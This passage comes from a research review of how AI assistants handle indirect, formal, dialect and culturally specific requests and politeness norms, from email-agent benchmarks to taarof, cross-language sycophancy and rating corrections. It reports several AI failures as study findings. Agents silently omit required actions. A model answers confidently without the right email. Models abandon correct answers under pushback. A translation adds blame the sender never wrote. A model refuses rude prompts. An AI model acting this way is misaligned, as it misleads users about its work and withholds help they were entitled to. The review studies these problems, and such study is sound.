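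English results give some reason to expect such gaps. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and similar systems on social questions. Among the 24 with published scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, those scores correlated strongly with accuracy on questions about safety and ethics (0.80) and less strongly with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56). The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was negative (−0.37), so models with higher scores tended, if anything, to avoid them less.

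The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. In one task, reward models had to score a morally acceptable action above an unacceptable one. INF-ORM-70B was the highest-scoring of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. With a generic question as the prompt, it scored the acceptable action higher in only 39% of properly matched pairs, compared with 99.6% when the prompt included an explicit instruction. The model could evidently tell the actions apart, but its scores reliably reflected the difference only with the instruction. If reward models respond to users' requests in the same way, they will judge replies less well for people who don't state everything they want.

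## How assistants handle indirect, formal and dialect requests

Assistants can do worse when users don't spell out what they want. This is hard to measure from ordinary conversations, because people who word their requests differently may be asking for different things. Researchers can rule that out by giving an assistant the same task in several wordings and checking whether it completes it each time.

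### One task in many wordings

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took requests to email assistants and used a language model to rewrite each one in ten styles. The indirect versions hinted at the request, stated a need, made an observation or expressed uncertainty. For example, the user might remark that an email leaves a point open, or mention that someone else has asked about it. A separate program produced versions in Indian, Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English by applying grammatical features that linguists have documented in each variety.

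Each rewording had to keep the numbers and other essential details of the original. A stronger model then judged whether the rewording asked for exactly the same thing and had the intended style. For most of the marked styles, the model also judged whether a person might really have typed it. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 120 rewordings and agreed completely on whether each one kept the original meaning.

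The experiment used three sets of tasks. In EnronQA, the system must find the right email in a person's inbox and answer a question about it. ToolTalk consists of 50 conversations in which an agent uses software tools, and a conversation counts as a success only if the agent takes every required action and no incorrect one. WorkBench has 90 email tasks in a simulated office, and the agent must leave the office's data in exactly the right state. The table shows by how many percentage points each wording raised or lowered the success rate of gpt-5.6-terra, the strongest of the three models tested. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

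| | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the original wording | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Non-grammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
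| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Indirect wording had the most consistent effect of any style, lowering success on all three sets of tasks. Direct rewordings had little effect on success, so having a model rewrite the request doesn't by itself explain the losses. The ToolTalk loss is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 11 to 35 points, because it was measured on 50 conversations.

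Indirect requests also lowered the other two models' success on ToolTalk, by 19.7 points for gpt-5.4-mini and 14.3 for Kimi K2.6. Although gpt-5.6-terra's success fell the most, it still completed about 30% of the indirect conversations, compared with roughly 18% and 25% for the others. A stronger model can therefore outperform others on indirect requests and still work less well for indirect users than for direct ones. Developers have since released stronger models, and it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed.

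The WorkBench result for indirect requests may overstate the effect of indirectness. Only 64 of the 90 indirect rewordings passed the checks, but the published comparison covers all 90 tasks. Chen and colleagues explain that each WorkBench instruction specifies a record to change, and rewordings that hid the action often left out the record too. If the comparison includes the rejected rewordings, some of the 10.7-point loss comes from requests that lacked necessary information. EnronQA doesn't have this problem, since all 400 indirect rewordings passed, but the loss there is only 13 questions.

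The formal requests lowered performance on both agent tasks but not on EnronQA. They were also courteous, because the rewriter's instructions suggested phrases such as "I wanted to check". Chen and colleagues suspect that such phrases bury the request. The verb that named the action in the original was still the main verb in 31% of the direct WorkBench requests, 16% of the formal ones and 5% of the indirect ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the verbose requests kept that main verb no more often than the formal ones did, yet lowered performance by only 1.9 points.

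### Actions left undone

When wording lowered the agents' success, it was mostly because the agents left out required actions. On ToolTalk, the share of required actions that gpt-5.6-terra took fell by 11.3 points with indirect requests and 10.3 points with formal ones. Its rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly in either case.

WorkBench shows the same pattern. With formal requests, the share of tasks in which the agent used no tools rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, while the share in which it made an unwanted change to the data fell from 8.9% to 4.8%. With indirect requests, the agent nearly always did something but often didn't finish. It failed 20.0% of tasks, up from 9.3%, although unwanted changes became, if anything, slightly less common. In about 14% of tasks, it failed without making an unwanted change, compared with under 1% for the original wording.

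An unsent email often does less harm than a wrong one, but it is harder to notice. Suppose a user writes, "I'm not sure Priya has seen the new meeting time", hoping that the assistant will tell her. The assistant looks up the meeting and replies that it is now at three o'clock. The reply is accurate and polite, and nothing in the sent folder looks wrong, so the user may find out only when Priya misses the meeting. Potts and Sudhof found this kind of silent mismatch in ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. If the company treats the lack of a complaint as approval, it may train the assistant to leave similar tasks undone.

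Users notice some omissions. An agent that used no tools may have asked the user a question instead, which WorkBench would still count as a failure. The answers to email questions gave users less warning. When the search failed to find the right email, gpt-5.6-terra still answered confidently in 176 of 237 cases and reported the information missing in only 55.

### Varieties of English

All four varieties of English lowered gpt-5.6-terra's accuracy on email questions, by 2.6 to 3.9 points. The results for the agent tasks were less consistent. Indian English had a large effect on ToolTalk and almost none on WorkBench, while Black South African English had no noticeable effect on either. Kimi K2.6 showed no significant loss with any of the varieties on the two sets of tasks it was tested on. Chen and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the weaker results may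 be due to chance.

The rewriting program also applied the features of each variety as often as it could. Chen and colleagues call this a deliberate worst case and make no claims about how individual speakers write. A Nigerian user who writes work emails in nearly standard English might see no loss.

Other studies have found drops in performance with different varieties and tasks. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took exam questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in standard American English and asked them again in other varieties. The model got 9.2% wrong in Indian English, 7.7% in African American English and 4.8% in Chicano English. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of dialect, because the score started at 100% and could only fall, and some of the original answers were presumably lucky guesses that the model might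 have missed on any second attempt.

Yang found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, still reasoned less accurately in African American English than in standard American English. The text had probably kept its meaning. In a separate test on tweets, a model that measures similarity of meaning scored African American English originals and their standard English versions at 0.92 on average, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Models may therefore recognise what a speaker of another variety is asking and still answer less well.

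### Hints in Korean and English

Asking a model what a speaker wants tests its understanding more directly. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, showed eight models pictures of people talking, each with an indirect request from one of the people shown. The models had to choose the speaker's intention from four options. Native speakers wrote and checked the requests, 57 in Korean and 45 in English.

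The requests had three levels of indirectness: conventionally indirect requests, strong hints such as "I wish we had some fresh air", and mild hints such as "The air feels stuffy". Some wrong options gave the literal meaning of the words, and others fitted the picture but not the speaker's purpose.

Six of the eight models did worse in Korean than in English, and average accuracy across all eight was about 70% in English and 57% in Korean. GPT-5.2 scored 82% in English and 78% in Korean, and Gemini 3 scored 93% and 88%. The gap was much wider for some small open models, such as Qwen3, which fell from 76% to 52%. The two exceptions, HyperCLOVA and KoLLaVA, had been adapted to Korean, but KoLLaVA scored only 33% even in Korean.

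The most common mistake was to treat a request as a plain statement. Given a messy room and a troubled face, for example, a model might interpret the speaker's words as only a description of the situation. Models sometimes inferred hidden meanings that weren't there. In Korean, they more often stopped at the literal meaning because they lacked information about relevant customs, such as those around food or differences between generations. Korean words that imitate sounds and movements also caused trouble.

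However, part of the gap comes from the mix of questions. The published averages imply that the English requests were divided evenly among the three levels, while only a small share of the Korean ones were conventional. Accuracy at each level gives a fairer comparison:

| | English, all models | Korean, all models | English, commercial models | Korean, commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | 80% | 77% | 91% | 100% |
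| Strong hint | 85% | 58% | 98% | 84% |
| Mild hint | 45% | 50% | 64% | 75% |

If each level counts equally, the gap for all eight models shrinks from 13 points to 8, and the three commercial models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and HyperCLOVA) do slightly better in Korean, at 86% compared with 84%. These three have trouble with strong hints in Korean, but the experiment is poor evidence that they are worse at understanding indirect Korean in general. The Korean requests were also not translations of the English ones, so the two sets may differ in difficulty even within a level.

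To check whether the models needed the pictures, Kim and colleagues shuffled the pictures so that each request appeared with an unrelated scene. Gemini 3 still chose the right answer about 80% of the time in both languages, so it could evidently infer many of the intentions from the words and the four options alone.

Multiple-choice tests may overstate how well a model understands hints, because real users don't provide options. *VakyArth* (2026), which uses questions written by native speakers to test understanding of implied meaning in several Indian languages, supports this concern. Every model did better in every language when choosing from a list of answers than when judging whether one statement followed from another. The areas of difficulty for models included indirect requests and refusals.

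### Polite and rude prompts

Many studies of politeness instead test whether a model gives better answers to polite users. For *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote exam instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. The researchers then gave models thousands of exam questions in each language.

The rudest instructions often lowered scores, but greater politeness didn't reliably raise them. In English, GPT-3.5 scored 60% with the politest instructions and 52% with the rudest. In Japanese, it did best with the second-rudest version and worst with the rudest. In Chinese, the politest and rudest versions both lowered its score. GPT-4's scores varied less, staying between 74% and 79% in English with no clear trend.

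Llama 2 was by far the most sensitive, with its score falling from 55% to 28% in English. Before it was trained on example replies and human feedback, its score fell only from 55% to 51%, so most of the sensitivity came from that training. In another test, Llama 2 often refused to answer rude prompts, and it may have done the same in the exam. All these models are now old, and GPT-4's steadier scores suggest that better models may be less sensitive to politeness.

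Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) extended this work to Hindi and Spanish in *No Universal Courtesy*. They released PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from apologetic requests to rude ones such as "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." Five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the prompts after a polite conversation, after a rude one, and with no earlier conversation.

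Mehta and colleagues conclude that courtesy or directness works best in English, deference in Hindi and assertiveness in Spanish. Their statistical tests support only part of this. In Spanish, rude prompts scored 0.068 points higher than friendly ones on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, the prompt's politeness made no significant difference, but replies were slightly better after a polite conversation than after a rude one. In Hindi, nothing had a significant effect.

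These differences in quality do not show that the models misread anyone's intentions. The task in an exam question is the same whether the instructions are rude or polite, and a model may interpret it correctly but still get the answer wrong. The PLUM prompts illustrated in the paper also state the task explicitly. Mehta and colleagues scored the replies automatically by averaging eight measures, including readability, conciseness and the absence of toxic language. If a user says the air feels stuffy because they want a window opened, a clear and courteous explanation of indoor air quality could score well on most of these measures, while a dull reply that did what the user asked could score badly.

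To detect a misreading, researchers need to know what the user wanted and check whether the reply provides it. But a reply can also fail for other reasons. Chen and colleagues examined 44 wrong answers that appeared only after they reworded a question, even though the search had found the right email. The model clearly misread the request in only six of them, for instance by giving a name when the user wanted a time. Nineteen contained claims that the emails did not support. Indirect wording can therefore make a model less accurate even when it seems to recognize the kind of answer the user wants.

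### Requests that people wrote themselves

The strongest evidence on indirect and formal wording comes from requests that a language model wrote, which may not resemble what people in any community type. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found, for example, that language models playing customers used expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for human participants.

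Those participants were in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They read descriptions of online shopping problems, then wrote their own messages in English to a customer-service agent based on GPT-4o. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person attempted four tasks.

The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though the older Black group had only 22 members.

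Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46% in India and 44% in both Kenya and Nigeria, compared with 49% for the white Americans. None of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect real differences, but its results give little support to the idea that a user's country predicts how well an assistant will serve them.

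The failures also differed from those in the email experiment. The agent left out a required action in 23% of tasks for speakers of African American English and 19% for speakers of standard American English. It took the right kind of action but got the details wrong in 39% of tasks for the first group and 25% for the second, a larger gap. Omission may therefore be the typical failure when requests are hinted at or phrased formally, but not the main problem for every group of users.

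Seshadri and colleagues read 45 of the failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user and 24% to the agent. Some participants had left out part of their instructions, which no agent could have guessed. But the researchers also count ambiguity as a source of user error, and someone from a community where listeners are expected to work out hints might blame the agent for that instead. The study did not measure how directly participants wrote, so it can't show whether indirectness contributed to the gap.

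Real prompts can also be indirect in ways that the email experiment didn't test. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Indirect requests rose from 34% to 42% of all requests. The share of task requests that didn't name the action rose from 37% to 52%. Expressions of politeness fell from 16% to 11%.

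Most of the growth in indirectness came from shorthand, such as "to English", and from text that users pasted in without instructions. These users were probably saving effort rather than protecting anyone's face. Questions like "Can you translate this song?" became rarer. Statements such as "I need this song translated", which are closer to the indirect requests in the email experiment, made up about a fifth of all requests in 2025.

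People choose which conversations to share, and they may prefer the ones that went well. ChatGPT also gained many new users between 2023 and 2025, so the change may come more from a different mix of users than from people changing their habits. Šekrst and Karlić took their prompts from a collection that covers 101 languages, and they encourage others to extend the analysis beyond English. They warn that their simple count of polite expressions would not work in Japanese or Korean, where grammar marks respect.

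## How well assistants' replies fit local norms of politeness

An assistant that understands a request still has to answer in a way that suits the user. A user who reads "that could work" must decide whether the assistant likes the plan or doubts it, and will probably judge by the conventions of their own community. A reply that sounds courteous to one reader can therefore sound cold or evasive to another.

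### A free taxi ride

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The driver still expects the fare, and the passenger should insist on paying. A foreigner who thanks the driver and gets out has misread the offer. This is taarof, the Persian custom of ritual offers and refusals. A driver who follows the custom makes the offer whether or not they want to give up the fare, so the words are poor evidence of what the driver wants.

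*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) turns such exchanges into a test called TaarofBench. In each of its 450 short role-plays, a model plays someone such as a passenger or a guest and replies to one remark. Persian custom calls for taarof in 70% of the role-plays. In the others it would be out of place, as when an employee has brought everyone a traditional drink and would be hurt if the chief executive declined it. The expected replies come from academic and cultural descriptions of taarof, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the scenarios. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50.

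The researchers tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, a small Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of that Llama model with extra training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people in three groups of 11. One group was heritage speakers, who typically learned Persian from their families while living in another country.

| Replies that met the expectation | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
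|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| The five models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Their high scores in scenarios where taarof was out of place are weak evidence that they know the custom, because a model with no knowledge of it could often get those scenarios right. Native speakers missed the expected reply nearly one time in five, so even Iranians don't fully agree with the benchmark.

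When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, every model did better in those that called for taarof. GPT-4o gained the most, 33 percentage points, and DeepSeek V3 rose from 37% to 69%. The two smaller models gained 11 to 13 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios, however, made little difference to the three larger models. They had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but applied it mainly in Persian conversations, so an Iranian who writes to an assistant in English would benefit less from it.

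Newer models may do better. The role-plays also include situations that assistants don't face in ordinary use, such as being offered a free taxi ride. A more relevant case would be a user who answers an offer of help with "please don't trouble yourself" and hopes the assistant will offer again. TaarofBench mostly measures whether a model can perform taarof, which is only indirect evidence of whether it would recognise a user's real wish. It also doesn't measure how often Iranians use taarof with chatbots.

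### Polite replies that break the custom

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by politeness. It rated 84.5% of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. At least 42.8% of the replies were therefore rated polite or somewhat polite but didn't meet those expectations. In one scenario, a co-worker offers to share their lunch and the model answers, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some," whereas an Iranian would normally decline first.

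This gap comes from one small model, so the exact figures may not apply to others, but it shows how a reward model could fail. A reward model that has learned general courtesy from other communities may give high scores both to the guest who accepts at once and to the guest who declines first. Training will then do little to make the chatbot decline first.

Some replies met the expectation for the wrong reason. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the user's gender, GPT-4o succeeded 44% of the time with women and 31% with men. It told one woman who offered to pay for dinner that men customarily pay for the meal. Taarof requires a friend to insist on paying in that situation, regardless of the other person's gender.

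Models can learn the custom fairly easily. On 105 scenarios set aside for testing, Llama 3 at first met the expectation in 37% of those that called for taarof. This rose to 58% with twelve worked examples in the prompt, 59% after training to imitate good replies, and 79% after direct preference optimisation, which was close to the native speakers' score. The trained models also did slightly better where taarof was out of place, which suggests they had not simply learned to refuse every offer, though only 27 scenarios tested this.

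The training set had just 532 examples, but GPT-4 wrote some of them and also judged the results, and the test covered the same kinds of taarof as the training. The result is good evidence that a model can learn a custom that scholars have described in detail. Writing examples would be harder for the many habits of politeness that have no such description.

### Hedged praise

Assistants can also misjudge politeness in English, where they have far more text to learn from. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, reused Yoon and colleagues' scenarios about giving feedback on a performance, and first had models choose from the same eight phrases as the human participants. When the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind about a poor performance, the larger models, like people, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". GPT-4o's choices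 correlated with people's at 0.75, compared with less than 0.2 for the smallest models. When the speaker wanted only to be informative, models sometimes softened criticism that people gave directly.

In a second experiment, 156 people and three large models wrote the feedback in their own words. Another 156 people then compared the replies and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. The models praised good performances, as people did, but they also kept hedging and using other forms of what Brown and Levinson call negative politeness, which people used less as the performance improved.

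Hedged praise can mislead a reader. Zhao and Hawkins give the example "your analysis seems reasonably sound", which might mean that the analysis has a weakness or might be the assistant's usual way of approving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human colleague hedges 10% of the time about good work and 60% of the time about flawed work. If good and flawed work are equally common, a hedge from this colleague means an 86% chance of a flaw. If an assistant hedges 50% of the time about good work and 60% of the time about flawed work, its hedge means only a 55% chance. A user who interprets the assistant like a colleague will look for problems that often aren't there.

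Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in the politeness strategies they used, so the preference for the models' replies doesn't mean that people like hedging. Zhao and Hawkins could not identify what explained the preference. If annotators choose hedged replies for some other quality, preference training could preserve the hedging by accident. The evaluators were also judging remarks addressed to somebody else, and might have felt differently about feedback on their own work. American writers used a wider range of strategies than British ones, but only 92 of the 624 human replies were British.

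### Five replies and eight countries

In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can vary their style by country. With advice from four professors who study culture, they chose six situations in which good manners differ between cultures, such as offering food, giving critical feedback and talking about achievements. They combined each with eight relationships, including husband and wife, boss and employee, and neighbours. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a conversation for each of the 48 combinations, with five possible replies that had the same message but differed in style. For example, a person describing a new study routine might sound proud, neutral or humble.

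For each conversation, three annotators from each of eight countries chose the reply they found most appropriate. Five models then saw the same conversations, all in English, and chose the best reply for each country. A choice counted as correct if it fell within a range based on the average and spread of that country's three answers.

| | Average of five models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
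| United States | 64% | 56% | 71% |
| Netherlands | 64% | 56% | 73% |
| Nigeria | 59% | 54% | 60% |
| China | 56% | 48% | 65% |
| Mexico | 56% | 46% | 67% |
| Japan | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| Korea | 52% | 48% | 56% |
| India | 49% | 44% | 54% |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. The scores fit that conclusion but are weak evidence for it. The gap between the United States and India is about seven conversations out of 48, and the judgements of three people can't represent India. The scoring also favours countries whose annotators disagree. A random guess succeeds 20% of the time when all three annotators choose the same reply, because only that reply counts as correct, but 60% of the time when they choose three neighbouring replies, because all three count.

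The annotators' choices also suggest that the right style depends on more than nationality. Indian annotators favoured more gratitude at work than within the family, while Nigerian annotators favoured insisting on food and gifts in every kind of relationship. An assistant that learned one "Indian style" would be wrong either at work or within the family, even if the annotators were typical.

### Drafts and translations

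When an assistant writes on someone's behalf, its habits affect how that person comes across. In the email experiment by Sakai and colleagues, AI drafts pulled Japanese and American employees' emails towards the style of the draft. The design partly explains the size of this effect, because the researchers generated six drafts for each scenario and used the most and least softened. An ordinary draft would usually change a writer's style less.

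The six drafts came from three models, each prompted once in English and once in Japanese. Across all the scenarios in the study, drafts from Japanese prompts had 10.5 softening or indirect expressions per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for English prompts. GPT-5.5 used the fewest, at 7.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most, at 10.3. As with taarof, the language of the prompt affected how polite the drafts were, but the choice of model mattered about as much.

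Japanese participants noticed the mismatch to some extent. On average, 90% of the words in their final emails came from the draft when it was softened, and 87% when it was direct. For Americans, the share was about 94% either way. Only 64% of Americans generated a draft in both tasks, compared with 97% of Japanese participants. One American who declined said that writing without AI "feels more genuine". The main results exclude people who did not use both drafts, so they describe willing users better than the whole workforce.

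Translation raises a similar problem, because the sender may be unable to read the result. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate into Japanese five emails from American employees to a supervisor. In the first prompt, they asked only for a translation. In the second, they also explained that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a suitably respectful tone. In the third, they added a description of Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native Japanese speakers imagined themselves as the supervisor and rated how appropriate each email was from 1 to 7.

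The plain translations averaged 5.52, those that took account of the reader 5.72, and those with etiquette instructions 5.83. Both prompts with cultural information did significantly better than the plain one, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Readers' willingness to do what the email asked rose from 5.41 to 5.64 with the etiquette instructions. These improvements are small, and readers already found the plain translations fairly appropriate.

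The prompts mainly changed the conventional parts of the emails. The plain translations addressed the supervisor by first name with an honorific ending, while the more detailed prompts produced family names and job titles, along with stronger apologies and thanks. The directness of the central request hardly changed.

One change altered what the sender said. In the original, an American employee asks for two more days because a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The translation made with full etiquette instructions adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may recognise this as customary modesty, but the employee has now accepted blame for a delay they had attributed to the dashboard. Tenzer and colleagues count the phrase as successful adaptation, and they may well be right, but a sender would probably want to know it had been added.

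### Who adapts to whom

People may also change their habits to suit an assistant. If their changed messages then become training data, the next assistant will learn from behaviour the previous one helped create. Sakai and colleagues describe part of this loop, in which recipients get used to the style of AI-drafted emails and may start to write that way themselves. Their experiment measured only the first step, how emails changed when people wrote them with a draft in a single session. They say it is unknown whether repeated use would change how people write without AI. They did not train a model on the edited emails, and the translation study did not follow writers or models over time.

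Training an assistant on a community's emails, including those it wrote, could bring its style closer to the local norm rather than make everyone write like the assistant. Suppose people in one community use 10 softening expressions per 100 words and their assistant uses 4. The assistant writes half of their emails, which they send unchanged, so emails in circulation average 7. If developers train the next version to match those emails, it will use 7, and the version after that 8.5. As long as people keep their own habits when they write unaided, the assistant's rate will gradually approach theirs.

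If, with each new version, people also move halfway towards the average email they read, both sides end up at 8. But if the developers never train on this community's emails, the assistant stays at 4 and the people eventually reach 4 too. These figures are invented, but they show that a study of the loop would have to measure how fast people and the assistant each adapt, and whose writing the assistant learns from.

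A similar loop could affect requests. A user whose hints keep failing may learn to give commands. The company's records would then contain fewer hints and fewer failures, even though the assistant had not improved and would still misread a newcomer who hinted. Šekrst and Karlić found that polite expressions in shared ChatGPT prompts declined between 2023 and 2025. This loop could explain the decline, but so could a change in who was using ChatGPT.

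### Agreement in different languages

Polite people often avoid open disagreement, and an assistant that does the same may endorse something false. This makes it hard to tell courtesy from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of sycophancy. Two studies from 2026 found that how much models agree with users varies with the language of the conversation.

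Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, took 353 opinions from tweets on subjects such as abortion, feminism and atheism. They told three older models that "one of my friends" held each opinion and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The models agreed this often:

| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
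|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 45% | 21% | 36% |
| Chinese | 18% | 8% | 43% |
| English | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| French | 18% | 12% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Spanish | 25% | 4% | 35% |

The differences are large, but they may have little to do with deference. The opinions concerned questions with no correct answer, and they belonged to a friend rather than the user. When a model agreed only in Arabic, the opinion was usually against abortion or feminism, which suggests that the model was expressing different views in Arabic. Gemini also openly disagreed with 55% of the opinions in Arabic, which does not look like courtesy. GPT-4o mini never disagreed in Arabic or Spanish, which looks more like politeness, but it could also have been avoiding controversy.

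Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models the same factual multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged each answer without suggesting another. This separates errors due to lack of knowledge from those due to yielding to pressure. On questions about common misconceptions, the small model Qwen 2.5 abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini's rate varied less across languages, from 16% to 26%.

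The language in which a model gives way most seems to depend more on the model than on the manners of the language's speakers. If the models were imitating local manners, we might expect them to give way more in Japanese than in English, but Qwen did the opposite. GPT-5.4 mini gave way most in English on questions about misconceptions and most in Japanese on a test of general knowledge. Pokharel and Agrawal also found that Llama 3.1 gave way most in Russian.

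Neither study separates courtesy from giving way on facts. Pokharel and Agrawal come closer, because they count a model as having held firm if it politely acknowledges the user's doubt but keeps its answer. But they recorded only the answers, not how courteous the replies were. A better test would have native speakers rate the courtesy of each reply and would separately record whether the model kept to the facts.

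Even then, researchers would have to decide how much courtesy is too much. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face. On average, the 11 models tested protected face 45 percentage points more than people did in replies to requests for advice and to Reddit posts by users who were clearly in the wrong. This is strong evidence that the models are gentler than those people. But Reddit users can be blunt with strangers, and a community that values softened criticism might consider some of the models' replies normal.

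The user's manner can also affect whether a model gives way. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* reports that a sophisticated tone made some models defer more than an explicit claim of expertise did. In Pokharel and Agrawal's experiment, GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 39% to 48% of its correct answers when the user said, "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer," but only 13% to 14% after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The other two models also gave way least to this milder challenge. If mild challenges are less effective when the model is wrong too, users who disagree gently will get fewer mistakes corrected than blunt users.

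## Ways to reduce the error, and the risk of stereotyping

Developers can try to correct for differences in expression when they collect feedback, when they train a model on it, or when the assistant talks to a user. Most corrections need some information about the person. If that information is only a country or a language, the correction may misjudge people who express themselves differently from most others in that group.

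### Fixed examples for every rater

Negatively correlated sampling gives annotators more varied replies to judge, but it doesn't show how strictly each annotator rates. A company can find that out with anchoring vignettes, which are fixed examples that everyone rates. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Participants also answered the same question about fictional people, such as Moses, who lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and suffers in silence.

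Chinese participants claimed more say than Mexicans did, by 0.67 standard deviations. But their answers about the fictional people showed that they had lower standards for what counted as having a say. After correction, the Chinese score was 0.36 lower than the Mexican one. King and colleagues also compared eyesight in China and Slovakia, where they could check the answers with an eye chart. The Chinese participants rated their own eyesight higher, but the Slovaks scored higher both on the chart and after the vignette correction.

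The simplest correction replaces a person's rating with its position among their ratings of the fixed examples. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes how three vignettes turn a five-point scale into a seven-point one, from below the lowest vignette to above the highest. Suppose two users each give a chatbot's reply four stars. One gave three fixed replies two, three and five stars, so the new reply falls between the second and third and scores 5 out of 7. The other gave them one, two and three stars, so the new reply is above all three and scores 7. Scoring is harder if a user gives two fixed replies the same rating or ranks them in an unexpected order.

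The method assumes that people apply the same standards to the vignettes as to the thing being measured, and that everyone understands each vignette in the same way. When King and colleagues tested a health question about someone who can run 20 kilometres, some participants in sub-Saharan Africa thought that only someone odd or mentally unwell would want to run that far. They would have rated this person less healthy than someone who could run only five kilometres.

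Both assumptions have sometimes failed in health surveys. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested widely used vignettes on 52,388 people in ten countries. People mostly applied consistent standards, but their understanding of the vignettes differed by country and social group. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* found that both assumptions failed in comparisons across eight African and Asian countries, although people within some of those countries understood the vignettes the same way.

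The second assumption would be especially doubtful for judgements of tone. If one of the fixed replies is blunt, people who dislike bluntness will rate it lower. The correction would wrongly treat this difference in taste as strictness and raise their other ratings. It would be safer to use fixed replies that differ in something people agree about, such as whether an answer is correct.

Even then, raters must be able to recognise the difference. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had AI judges rate right and wrong answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings of right and wrong answers were 1.59 points apart when the judges had to work out the correct answer themselves, and 3.30 points apart when they were given it.

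Vignettes also take time to answer. King and colleagues usually used five to seven for each question, though they found that two or three well-chosen ones gave much of the benefit. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures instead because written vignettes are complex and slow to answer. Few users would rate several fixed replies before pressing thumbs-up, so the method suits paid annotators better.

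Annotators' explanations could provide similar information without extra examples. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) uses them to convert four-category ratings into scores from 0 to 100. The scores were finer than the ratings, but agreement between annotators did not improve. A person who softens criticism will also soften the explanation, so this method needs a speaker model too.

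### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a spread of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply. The probability that a person chooses reply a over reply b is then

P(a over b) = Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents differences caused by hidden context, such as who the annotator was, so it need not shrink as the company collects more data.

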